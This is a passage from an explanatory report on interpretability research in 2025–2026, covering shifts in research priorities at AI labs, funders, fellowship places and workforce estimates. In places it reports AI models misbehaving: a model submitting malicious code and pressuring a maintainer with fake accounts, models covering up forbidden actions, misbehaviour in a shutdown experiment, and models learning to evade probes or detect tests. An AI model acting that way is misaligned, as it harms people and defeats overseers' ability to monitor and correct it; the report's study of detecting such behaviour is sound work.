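In 2026 critics began to question the pragmatic approach itself. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that interpretability research can be judged by whether researchers learned something true about a model or by whether they improved a result, such as the rate at which they catch deception. The pragmatic approach is supposed to use both tests, but Yogesh expects the second to take over because its results are easier to read. Work on a model's internals takes extra effort and must compete with black-box methods that don't need it. The projects that survive will be the ones that outperform those methods, and they may not be the ones that teach researchers the most.

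Someone choosing between approaches on score alone could easily drop the one that might matter more for the next generation of models. For example, a project might reveal how a model represents its own goals but catch slightly less bad behaviour than a cleverly worded prompt.

The DeepMind team had tried to prevent this by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding. For example, researchers can look for a hidden goal in a model, or use their explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving its user. Such tasks narrow the gap between measuring performance and measuring understanding, but they don't entirely close it, because researchers can also pass them with a lucky guess or a crude search, as the dispute over the 2025 auditing game showed.

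Yogesh cites Anthropic's activation verbalizers, language models that describe activations in English, as work that may fail both practically and scientifically. They can make things up, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. But their tool also helped find faulty training data and an implanted goal, so the charge of practical failure is too strong, though the scientific criticism is more persuasive.

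Another criticism is that a good proxy task can turn into a bad one. If a researcher keeps tuning a lie detector on a test in which models write "I should lie now", it may end up recognising only that sort of confession. Nanda, Smith and colleagues give this example themselves and advise researchers to look regularly for ways a task could mislead them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review, objects that this advice doesn't specify who should check, when, or how they would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal.

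A commenter on DeepMind's announcement pointed out that researchers can often extract a secret from a current model by forcing its answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is". The method does well on current proxy tasks, but the commenter expected it to fail on cleverer models that can detect the trick. A team that always chose the simplest winning method might therefore neglect tools it will need later. The commenter suggested training models to detect the trick and testing the methods on them. Nanda liked experiments like this, which test one expected problem, but he didn't trust artificial models for open-ended exploration.

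### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team announced its own change on 3 December 2026, a year after DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

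Eighteen months from the announcement is June 2028. That period includes Anthropic's 2027 target for detecting most model problems, but it ends well before 2030 to 2035, when Dario Amodei expected an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's team was also planning over a much shorter period than DeepMind's ten years.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which may become less informative as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the shutdown experiment of 2025, the DeepMind team could find out why Gemini had misbehaved by reading its reasoning. If future models no longer write down such reasons, researchers following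 the same rule of trying simple methods first will turn to probes and other internal methods more often.

Anthropic also had more misbehaviour to explain, because its models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In a July 2026 test that the UK AI Security Institute described that October, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. After such an incident, a company needs to find out and publicly explain what the model was trying to do and what in its situation led it to act that way. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and his team has put significant effort into such investigations.

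A third reason is that seeing what a round of training changed inside a model might let researchers predict where the improvement would fail. Attempts to make Claude behave well often carry over poorly to new situations, and work on its character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Anthropic's team is keeping some basic science, mainly on how models think and how the effects of training generalise. On its web page, Anthropic describes the change mildly, saying that it now "increasingly" applies its methods to real models. The team also kept publishing research on individual components during 2026. The May edition of *Circuits Updates* included a study of whether a feature's connections to later parts of a network predict how well the feature steers behaviour, and the June edition introduced a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

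In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), a participant in an Anthropic fellowship programme and a colleague at the company, tested single neurons on safety tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped to show that most of the methods tested for removing dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it. A companion article argues, much as Cammarata does, that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. So researchers were still studying the smallest parts of a network, but they now compared them with rival tools on practical problems.

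### Did outside critics cause the changes?

Nanda, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind credit Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Stephen Casper, Christopher Potts and several others with making many of the same points earlier, and they thank Shah for having been right well before they were. The people who influenced them included prominent critics from the alignment community as well as interpretability researchers and academics.

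But the critics' arguments had been public since 2023, and the team still spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It changed its mind after testing them on practical tasks, where other methods did better. Its members write that without those experiments they would have struggled to reach the same conclusion with any confidence. The critics probably helped the team choose a better test, but it changed course mainly because of the results. The team denies that it did so to prove itself useful to Google, and says that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Employees would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the shift does closely match what people outside the company had been recommending.

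Outside opinion probably mattered less at Anthropic. Lindsey's reasons come from the behaviour of new models and the demands of the company's safety work, and they would apply even if nobody had criticised sparse autoencoders. They also make interpretability more necessary, so a research manager who read his announcement might well conclude that the team needed more people.

As for the warning by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, the people who controlled research jobs had come to share some of the critics' doubts. They responded by giving their teams different work, a much milder step than cutting them.

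### Did the teams shrink?

The public evidence about staffing is poor. The DeepMind announcement has eight authors, who call on other researchers to join them in pragmatic work. They announce no cuts, but they give no headcount from before or after the change. Gao gives none for OpenAI either. Nanda, Smith and colleagues mention that Lindsey's group at Anthropic had five people in December 2025, but that group was one part of the company's interpretability effort. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues listed 20 authors in May 2026, all under Anthropic's name. That list doesn't show that the interpretability effort grew, because it includes people such as Evan Hubinger who work on alignment more broadly.

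Doubts about the old methods didn't close off a career at a leading company for at least three researchers. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels led the 2025 paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which reported some of the field's most discouraging results. By December 2025 Engels was a co-author of DeepMind's announcement, and by May 2026 Kantamneni was a lead author of Anthropic's paper on verbalizers. Christina Lu, another co-author of that paper, had led a trainee project under Lindsey that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. But these three were unusually successful, so we can't tell from their careers how many others found no place.

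## Who pays for interpretability research, and who could withdraw?

No reliable public total exists for spending on interpretability, because AI companies don't disclose what their teams cost and the largest foundations report their grants under the broader heading of technical AI safety. The figures they do publish still show that a few organisations supply much of the money and want different things in return.

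Companies probably pay the most for interpretability research. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some people his foundation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. Suppose a company employs 20 interpretability researchers, the number who signed Anthropic's paper on verbalizers, and pays them an average of $1 million a year. Their pay alone would total $20 million, half of what Berger's foundation planned to spend in 2025 on an open call covering 21 areas of safety research. The $1 million is a guess, but even at half that, the team's pay would be large by the standards of charitable funding.

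Interpretability researchers at AI companies depend on their managers for their jobs. At Google DeepMind and Anthropic, managers responded to disappointing results by changing projects. Researchers at universities and non-profits, or on personal grants, depend on outside funders, so the alignment community's opinion can affect them more directly.

### The largest alignment-motivated funder

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 such grants. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, explained that better AI models had made experiments more tractable, so the field lacked money and people more than ideas.

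A funder whose budget grows this fast can lose enthusiasm for interpretability without cutting its funding, so a smaller share of the budget is poor evidence that researchers have lost money. Coefficient's letter doesn't give interpretability's share of the total, but the total grew 3.4-fold. To use invented shares as an example, if interpretability's had fallen from 30 to 9 per cent, the field would still have received slightly more in 2025 ($14.1 million) than in 2024 ($13.8 million).

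The people who assess the grants know the field well. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a fellowship with the foundation's technical team, lists interpretability among the subjects of two programme officers, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau. Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, and Nadeau has done interpretability research. They can probably spot a weak proposal that would impress an outsider, and they have less reason than most donors to base their view of the field on a popular forum post.

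For the wider picture, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, estimates what each large donor gives to AI safety of every kind, including policy work:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
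| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Taken at face value, they put Coefficient's share at about three-quarters in 2025 and a little over half in 2026. Researchers would therefore have more funders to approach if Coefficient lost interest, but most of the other donors have their own priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His listed priorities include speed limits for AI, certification of data centres and off-switches, but not interpretability, though the fund may still support it.

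Individuals have a smaller pool of money to draw on. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to independent researchers and new projects, but the *Bulletin* puts its giving at about $3 million and warns of delays during a "transitional period". Manifund, a platform on which regrantors make their own funding decisions, made 234 grants in 2025 averaging about $26,000, which might support a researcher for a few months. A person who depends on such grants can run out of money because a small fund is reorganising, regardless of what its staff think of sparse autoencoders.

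Coefficient is short of grant-makers. Berger warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By May, according to the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it expected to give away about $1 billion for AI from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The post says that the lack of one grant-maker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this because he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. Coefficient's side replied that some organisations could do good with more money, but not enough good to meet its standard, and that others were waiting for somebody to have time to look at them.

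According to the same post, some of Coefficient's staff now put more effort into identifying gaps, finding founders and helping to set up new organisations, and they closed a call for proposals to make time for this. The projects they want include a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning, and more outside auditors. None of these is mainly about interpretability. Under this approach, an academic with a good idea about model internals may find it harder to get it considered, even if nobody at Coefficient thinks less of the idea.

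### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

The best evidence of what this funder wants is the call for applications it issued in February 2025, when it was named Open Philanthropy. The *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing, projects of up to two years, a new professor's laboratory or an entire institute. Applicants began with a 300-word summary.

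Open Philanthropy put a star on its eight favourite areas and a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar, leaving ten unmarked. Seven of the 21 areas formed a group called "model transparency". One more, on estimating rare misbehaviour, also relied on model internals. "White-box" here means having access to those internals:

| Area | Status | Work Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
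| Applications of white-box techniques | Favoured | Practical safety tasks, with comparisons against the best black-box methods |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favoured | Estimates of failures too rare to find by sampling |
| Activation monitoring | Unmarked | Probes that catch harmful actions while a model runs |
| Finding feature representations | Unmarked | Tests of, and alternatives to, sparse autoencoders |
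| Toy models | Unmarked | Small networks that explain puzzles in large ones, or that researchers can fully reverse-engineer |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Unmarked | Shared tests of whether a method works |
| Externalising reasoning | Unmarked | Small models that do more of their reasoning in text |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | New kinds of model that are easier to interpret |

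Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), shows how far the funder had already accepted the critics' case. The funder wanted applied white-box projects to compare the strongest available white-box and black-box methods. As a warning, it cited a study in which steering a model with sparse autoencoder features reduced bias no better than careful prompting. It expected current techniques to fail at many of the tasks it listed because their explanations weren't faithful enough to the model, and it offered to fund research into why they failed.

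This is close to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's complaint that people could do better without interpretability. But Open Philanthropy made the comparison a condition of the grant and put the area among its favourites. A donor who thinks a method is unproven has a reason to pay for a fair test of it, at least until the tests have kept coming out badly for a while.

Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for complete reverse engineering of small networks, but not of frontier models. It wrote that the full analysis of a single toy network had given the field a concrete example of success and a place to test new techniques. It worried that people would generalise too much from that one example, so it wanted many more, such as networks that do Bayesian updating, networks that carry out simple logical operations, and tiny attention-only language models.

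Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants gave a lukewarm assessment of sparse autoencoders a month before the DeepMind team published its disappointing results. The guide describes them as a significant breakthrough and then lists their faults, including errors that didn't seem to be going away. Applicants had to explain which weakness they would tackle, and Open Philanthropy preferred substantially new techniques to small improvements on an established score. A researcher who had spent 2024 improving reconstruction accuracy by a few per cent would have needed a new project for the application.

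Open Philanthropy used a dagger to mark designing more transparent models from scratch as a topic with a high bar for funding. It thought this work had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal. Leo Gao's networks, in which most connections are zero, would probably have fallen into this category. Gao works at OpenAI and doesn't need a foundation's approval, but an academic who wanted to extend his work would have had to meet the high bar.

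Some of the unstarred areas look stronger now than they did then. Open Philanthropy wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had shown probes to be useful for realistic oversight. Given the DeepMind team's later results with a probe for harmful requests, a funder following the evidence might star activation monitoring today.

The stars are also a weaker guide to funding than they appear. Open Philanthropy set no budget for any area, so an unstarred area with excellent applicants could have received more than a starred one with poor applicants. It said that its choice of stars reflected what its evaluators knew about, and that its priorities would probably change. The total of $157 million for the year, almost four times the planned $40 million, suggests that it found plenty of proposals it liked, although that total includes grants made outside the call.

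Funding can be concentrated even when several donors contribute, as one of the largest known commitments shows. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit whose research includes interpretability. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a grant record that lists a single Coefficient grant of $28.7 million over three years. If that record is right, the other donors could not replace Coefficient's money even by doubling their contributions.

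### Schmidt Sciences pays for deception research

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic science in general, and the *Bulletin* describes its AI programme as aimed more at beneficial uses and faster progress than at safety. It can therefore keep funding interpretability after people who fear catastrophe lose interest.

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals, due by 26 May, for an interpretability pilot. It offered $300,000 to $1 million a project over one to three years and accepted individuals as well as universities and non-profits. Projects had to develop methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. Schmidt Sciences defines such behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. This definition covers flattery and false confidence as well as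 the scheming that worries the alignment community.

Schmidt Sciences called interpretability "uniquely promising" for this purpose and said that supervised probes were currently the best detectors. But to succeed, tools must outperform methods without access to a model's weights and work in realistic cases beyond the usual academic benchmarks. The foundation also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability-based steering. If the pilot makes meaningful progress, it may lead to a much larger investment.

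Schmidt Sciences also planned a competition, described in its *AI Interpretability*. Red teams would devise examples of deceptive reasoning, and blue teams would try to detect them without knowing in advance which behaviours to look for. This is a sensible response to the 2025 auditing game, where investigators could find the answer by searching documents, though the competition would test only the deceptions the red teams think of.

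In its interpretability call, Schmidt Sciences would not fund work on better sparse autoencoder objectives unless the applicant measured their effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded general-purpose auditing, forecasts of how models generalise, and uses of interpretability to make scientific discoveries, unless the work directly assessed deception. Some of this work might fit its separate call on trustworthy AI, which offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another. Still, a linguist studying how a model represents grammar would have had to add an experiment on deception to qualify for the interpretability money.

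The foundation also limits indirect costs, the charge a university adds for buildings and administration, to 10 per cent. American research universities often charge the government more than 50 per cent, so a department may have to cover part of the cost of a project the foundation funds.

Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences now make similar demands, though for different reasons, so having two funders protects researchers less than it appears to. A researcher who can show that a probe beats a prompted language model has a good case with both, but one whose only result is a circuit diagram, however elegant, would struggle to get funding from either.

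### Public money

Governments pay mainly for shared equipment and for safety research in general. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern University. The project runs large open models on shared computers. Researchers send it short programs that specify which activations to read or change, and it returns the results. This lets them experiment on models far too large for their own laboratories' machines.

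This lowers the cost of every other grant in the field, but it doesn't pay many salaries, so a student who uses it still needs separate funding. Governments can also cut public funding for reasons unrelated to interpretability. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though Congress largely refused.

The UK AI Security Institute employs researchers who study model internals and also gives grants. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered awards of up to £1 million. Interpretability was one of many eligible subjects. The project's partners included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so its support was not purely public. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) had already pointed applicants to three of the institute's other schemes, including grants for work on systemic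 risks and a bounty for new evaluations.

A government institute has a reason to fund interpretability that doesn't depend on forum opinion. It must advise ministers about models that companies are already selling, and black-box tests become less informative when models can detect that they are being tested. But a minister can redirect the institute to work on other problems, perhaps cyberattacks or terrorism, and researchers would then have to show that interpretability helps with those.

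### Investors and the market for explanations

The largest single sum in the field came from investors. In February 2026 Goodfire, the interpretability company where Nick Cammarata works, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* also lists investments from Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt, who supports the field as a philanthropist too.

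The sum is almost as large as all of Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025. The comparison overstates the company's research funding, because its money has to last for several years and pay for engineers, computing and sales as well as research. But the money is available specifically for interpretability, and few of the investors on the list need to believe a catastrophe is coming to expect a return.

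Goodfire offers investors two businesses. One helps customers find out what a model has learned, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. The company reports that it halved a language model's rate of hallucinations (confident false statements) by using interpretability during training. The other business looks for scientific knowledge inside specialised models. Goodfire and its partner Prima Mente identified a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model trained on chemical marks on DNA. Schmidt Sciences excluded most work of the second kind from its call for proposals, so a researcher interested in it would have a better chance of funding from investors.

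The incidents of 2026 made explanations of AI behaviour more valuable. OpenAI's staff spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire that summer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026). The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

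The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work. Altman's interest suggests that projects don't have to be pragmatic to attract money now, because Cammarata's argument about single neurons concerns the basic structure of networks.

Investors can withdraw too. They have already paid for their shares, so the risk comes when Goodfire needs its next funding round. If customers decide that ordinary testing is good enough, Goodfire will have to find another product, and its basic research is likely to suffer before its sales do. A company that bought Goodfire could also keep the researchers but stop them from publishing. Nicholas / Heather Kross would see a further problem, since a company that sells better ways to train models may speed up the AI progress that alignment donors fear.

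### When alignment money has left before

Alignment researchers have lost a major funder before. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the autumn it had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. Its entire staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

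Some researchers had already left jobs or hired staff because of those promises. Others had received money and now worried that FTX's creditors would demand it back. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Open Philanthropy, the largest possible replacement funder, invited people who had lost funding to apply, but it also paused most new commitments in the same causes while it reconsidered its standards. I know of no full count of who found new funding and who left the field.

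FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold the shares to other investors, but Anthropic kept the cash and its interpretability team carried on. FTX money could therefore have funded both a grant-funded researcher and an Anthropic employee, but only the grant recipient would have lost her income when FTX failed.

Doubts about research had nothing to do with that collapse, but much more to do with the end of the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk. The team studied the mathematics of idealised reasoners, such as how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely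 to succeed in time. By June the team was no longer at MIRI.

MIRI still had money, but its leaders had stopped believing that agent foundations research would help soon enough. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe feared a similar loss of confidence in interpretability. Some of the researchers carried on without MIRI. Abram Demski kept working on agent foundations independently, while Tsvi Benson-Tilsen turned to the genetics of human intelligence. The field lost the employer that had paid several people to work on it together for years.

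Interpretability is better protected than agent foundations was. MIRI's agent foundations team had few potential employers, since no company could sell its theorems and few universities had posts for such work. An interpretability researcher can apply to AI companies, a venture-backed start-up or a computer science department. Researchers who will only work on reverse-engineering entire networks are closest to the MIRI team's position.

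Coefficient stopped taking applications for a programme on AI and forecasting on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer of them than it had announced. Forecasting is a much smaller field than AI safety, and technical safety remains among Coefficient's main concerns, but the notice shows that a programme can shrink after people have applied and before their proposals are decided on.

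### How exposed is a researcher?

These cases suggest a rough way to estimate what a withdrawal would cost. Let sᵢ be the share of a researcher's budget that comes from funder i, cᵢ the fraction that this funder cuts, and R the replacement money she finds, as a share of her original budget. Her loss is then

L = Σ sᵢcᵢ − R

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose alignment-motivated funders turn against interpretability and cut their support by 60 per cent. Other foundations cut theirs by 20 per cent, governments and universities cut nothing, and companies remove 10 per cent of their interpretability posts.

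| | Independent researcher | University group | Company employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from alignment-motivated funders | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Share from other foundations | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Share from government and university | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Share from employer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Loss before replacement | 56% | 22% | 10% |
| Replacement | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Final loss | 46% | 14% | 2% |

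For the independent researcher, the first step is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and subtracting the replacement leaves an expected loss of 0.46. Funders tend to either renew a small grant or end it, so she is unlikely to receive 54 per cent of her old income. The result is better understood as an average over many people like her, nearly half of whom might have to stop.

The university group loses 14 per cent of its budget, but its members don't share the loss equally. The university pays the professor's salary, and government grants may already commit money to particular students. A postdoctoral researcher hired with alignment money could lose her job while the group seems to be doing well.

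The company employee's figure of 2 per cent depends on her employer reassigning most of the people it removes from interpretability. But if managers move 70 per cent of the team's time from reverse-engineering to practical safety problems, the same formula gives a 70 per cent loss of time for reverse-engineering, with nothing to replace it. An academic on a government grant might keep far more of her time for reverse-engineering.

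For every further 10 percentage points that alignment-motivated funders cut, the independent researcher would lose 9 points of her budget and the university group 3. If those funders disappeared, as the FTX Future Fund did, she would lose 82 per cent and the group 26 per cent, assuming replacement funding stayed the same. But replacement funding would probably fall too, because everyone who had lost a grant would apply to the remaining funders at once.

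The calculation also leaves out growth in safety budgets. If a funder doubled its safety budget while halving interpretability's share, cᵢ would be zero and these researchers would lose nothing on average, but money could still move between them. For example, a funder that wants comparisons with black-box methods may give a larger grant than before to an independent researcher who builds probes, and nothing to one who trains sparse autoencoders.

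## What has happened to jobs and training places?

Many people enter AI safety research through a fellowship, working with an experienced mentor for about ten weeks, so the choice of mentors largely decides what newcomers work on. MATS, one such fellowship, deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research in the cohort that began in January 2025, three months after Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe published their warning. It made more room for evaluations and for oversight and control, which includes ways to use models safely even if they are misaligned. This is the clearest case of people in the alignment community taking training places away from interpretability.

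MATS had 87 would-be mentors for that cohort, who together wanted 223 fellows, but MATS could take only 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grant-making organisations rated the would-be mentors. MATS accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers among them.

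The advisers may have doubted the value of interpretability, but MATS would also have had a reason to cut it if they had liked it, because there was so much of it already. The published figures on its share are patchy:

| MATS cohort | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | One-fifth of final projects (mechanistic interpretability only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 52% of presentations |
| Winter 2024–25 | Deliberately reduced |
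| Summer 2026 | 8 of 34 streams doing empirical research |

The first figure comes from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* and the second from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. A talk about testing a model for deception could feature interpretability if the speaker had used a probe, but the same project might not count as mechanistic interpretability. The figures therefore don't show that interpretability more than doubled its share within a year, and the later fall may look steeper than it was.

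MATS has also grown, from about 80 fellows in the winter of 2024–25 to 98 in the summer of 2025 (MATS, 2025) and 120 in the summer of 2026. If interpretability's share had fallen from 33 to 22 per cent between the first and last of these cohorts, it would still have had about 26 places.

### Getting in during 2026

The best data on entry come from the summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, a success rate of 5.7 per cent. After two rounds of screening, 804 people could apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors. The streams then ranked the applicants they wanted.

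MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares the main kinds of empirical stream. It leaves out Neel Nanda's stream, which selects its own fellows, so it understates the number of interpretability places:

| Kind of stream | Streams | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
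| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |

Three-quarters of the people who reached this stage applied to at least one interpretability stream, so doubts about the field had not put newcomers off. But similar or larger numbers applied to the other two kinds of stream, and interpretability had fewer places to apply to. It had about 76 applicants per stream, compared with 48 for control and oversight. Interpretability streams ranked about five people each, slightly more than control streams did, so the lower success rate probably reflects a shortage of mentors rather than stricter selection.

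These categories overlap. One stream counts as both interpretability and control, and many people applied to several categories. Two papers that MATS lists alongside its winter 2025 cohort tested whether models can learn to evade probes. Someone who can build a probe could do that work in a control stream and would not appear in a count of interpretability places.

Interpretability's share will be harder to measure from now on. It was one of five MATS tracks in the winter of 2024–25, but by the autumn of 2026 MATS had put it in a broad "Empirical" track with control, evaluations and several other subjects. Applicants to this track should be able to explain why their work would reduce the risk from advanced AI, not only whether it could be published. Students interested in neural networks only for their own sake would find this harder than a coding test.

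The content of the interpretability streams has changed too. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, Nanda offers projects that may use a model's internals or just its written reasoning, whichever works better. Arthur Conmy, also of the Google DeepMind team, offers projects that compare interpretability techniques with simpler ones on safety problems. But the Alignment Research Center was also looking for fellows with a strong mathematical background to help it explain mechanistically how networks behave, so a newcomer could still find a place to do ambitious work.

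Other programmes show a similar mixture. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that accepts people without research experience, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Of these, 18 were in mechanistic interpretability, or at most 14 per cent, though SPAR also covers policy, security and biology. In mid-2026 ARENA, a course for future alignment researchers, still spent one of its main teaching weeks on mechanistic interpretability and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It spent a week each on reinforcement learning and evaluations. ARENA had also added lessons on probes and newer tools for reading activations, as well as a chapter on alignment science.

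### How many people work in the field?

Two estimates from 2025 put the number of interpretability researchers in the low hundreds, but neither is precise enough to show whether the field has since grown or shrunk.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) between them. Two people who each spend half their working time on safety count as one FTE. The ten organisations labelled "interpretability" have 122 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, the interpretability company Goodfire 29, the non-profit Transluce 15, and David Bau's university group 12. The other six share the remaining 26.

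The analyst estimated these numbers by looking at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, and then making what he called an "intuitive guess". He gave each organisation only one label, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count towards interpretability, including any who do something else, while the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't count at all. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current total might also be too low, perhaps by 50 to 100 per cent.

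The analysis also estimates that technical safety staff grew by 21 per cent a year, but it assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so it can show new organisations but not redundancies. A team that had shrunk from 20 people to 10 would appear to have had 10 all along.

Six of the ten interpretability organisations, with almost half of the jobs (57 of 122 FTEs), were founded in 2024, the year of Saphra and Wiegreffe's warning. None of the five organisations that the analysis dates to 2025 has the interpretability label. That could be an early sign of falling interest, but five is a small number, and founders may have filled the obvious gaps the year before.

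The other estimate separates the field's two main approaches. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on explaining networks as circuits, while the same review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 work on using lighter tools for present safety problems. If both ranges are right, reverse-engineering had about two to seven times as many FTEs. The review covers the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, so the figures mostly describe the field just before Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction.

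The ranges may well be wrong. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) warns that its writers are specialists in almost none of the subjects they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information and don't explain how they estimated FTEs. The people named in the "pragmatic" entry include Dario Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers. A third entry, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Other interpretability*, has the same ten names and the same range of 30 to 60, so adding up all three would probably count one group twice.

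### Vacancies and workshops

There seems to be no public count of interpretability vacancies for 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because employers that lose interest in a subject often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Arb Research found interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late 2025, which rules out a general closure by then, but a team can keep its current staff for years without hiring anyone new.

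Workshops provide little evidence either. *BlackboxNLP*, the main workshop of the older academic tradition, met for the eighth time in November 2025. In the proceedings, *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), the organisers call the need to understand language systems "more pertinent than ever", but they have an interest in saying so. Academics also held a Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025), where one poster measured how much a deception probe adds to a monitor that sees only a model's outputs. More than 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, but interpretability was only one of its subjects. These meetings show that people still had places to present their work, but identifying a trend would require submission figures for the same workshop over several years.

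### What individual researchers did

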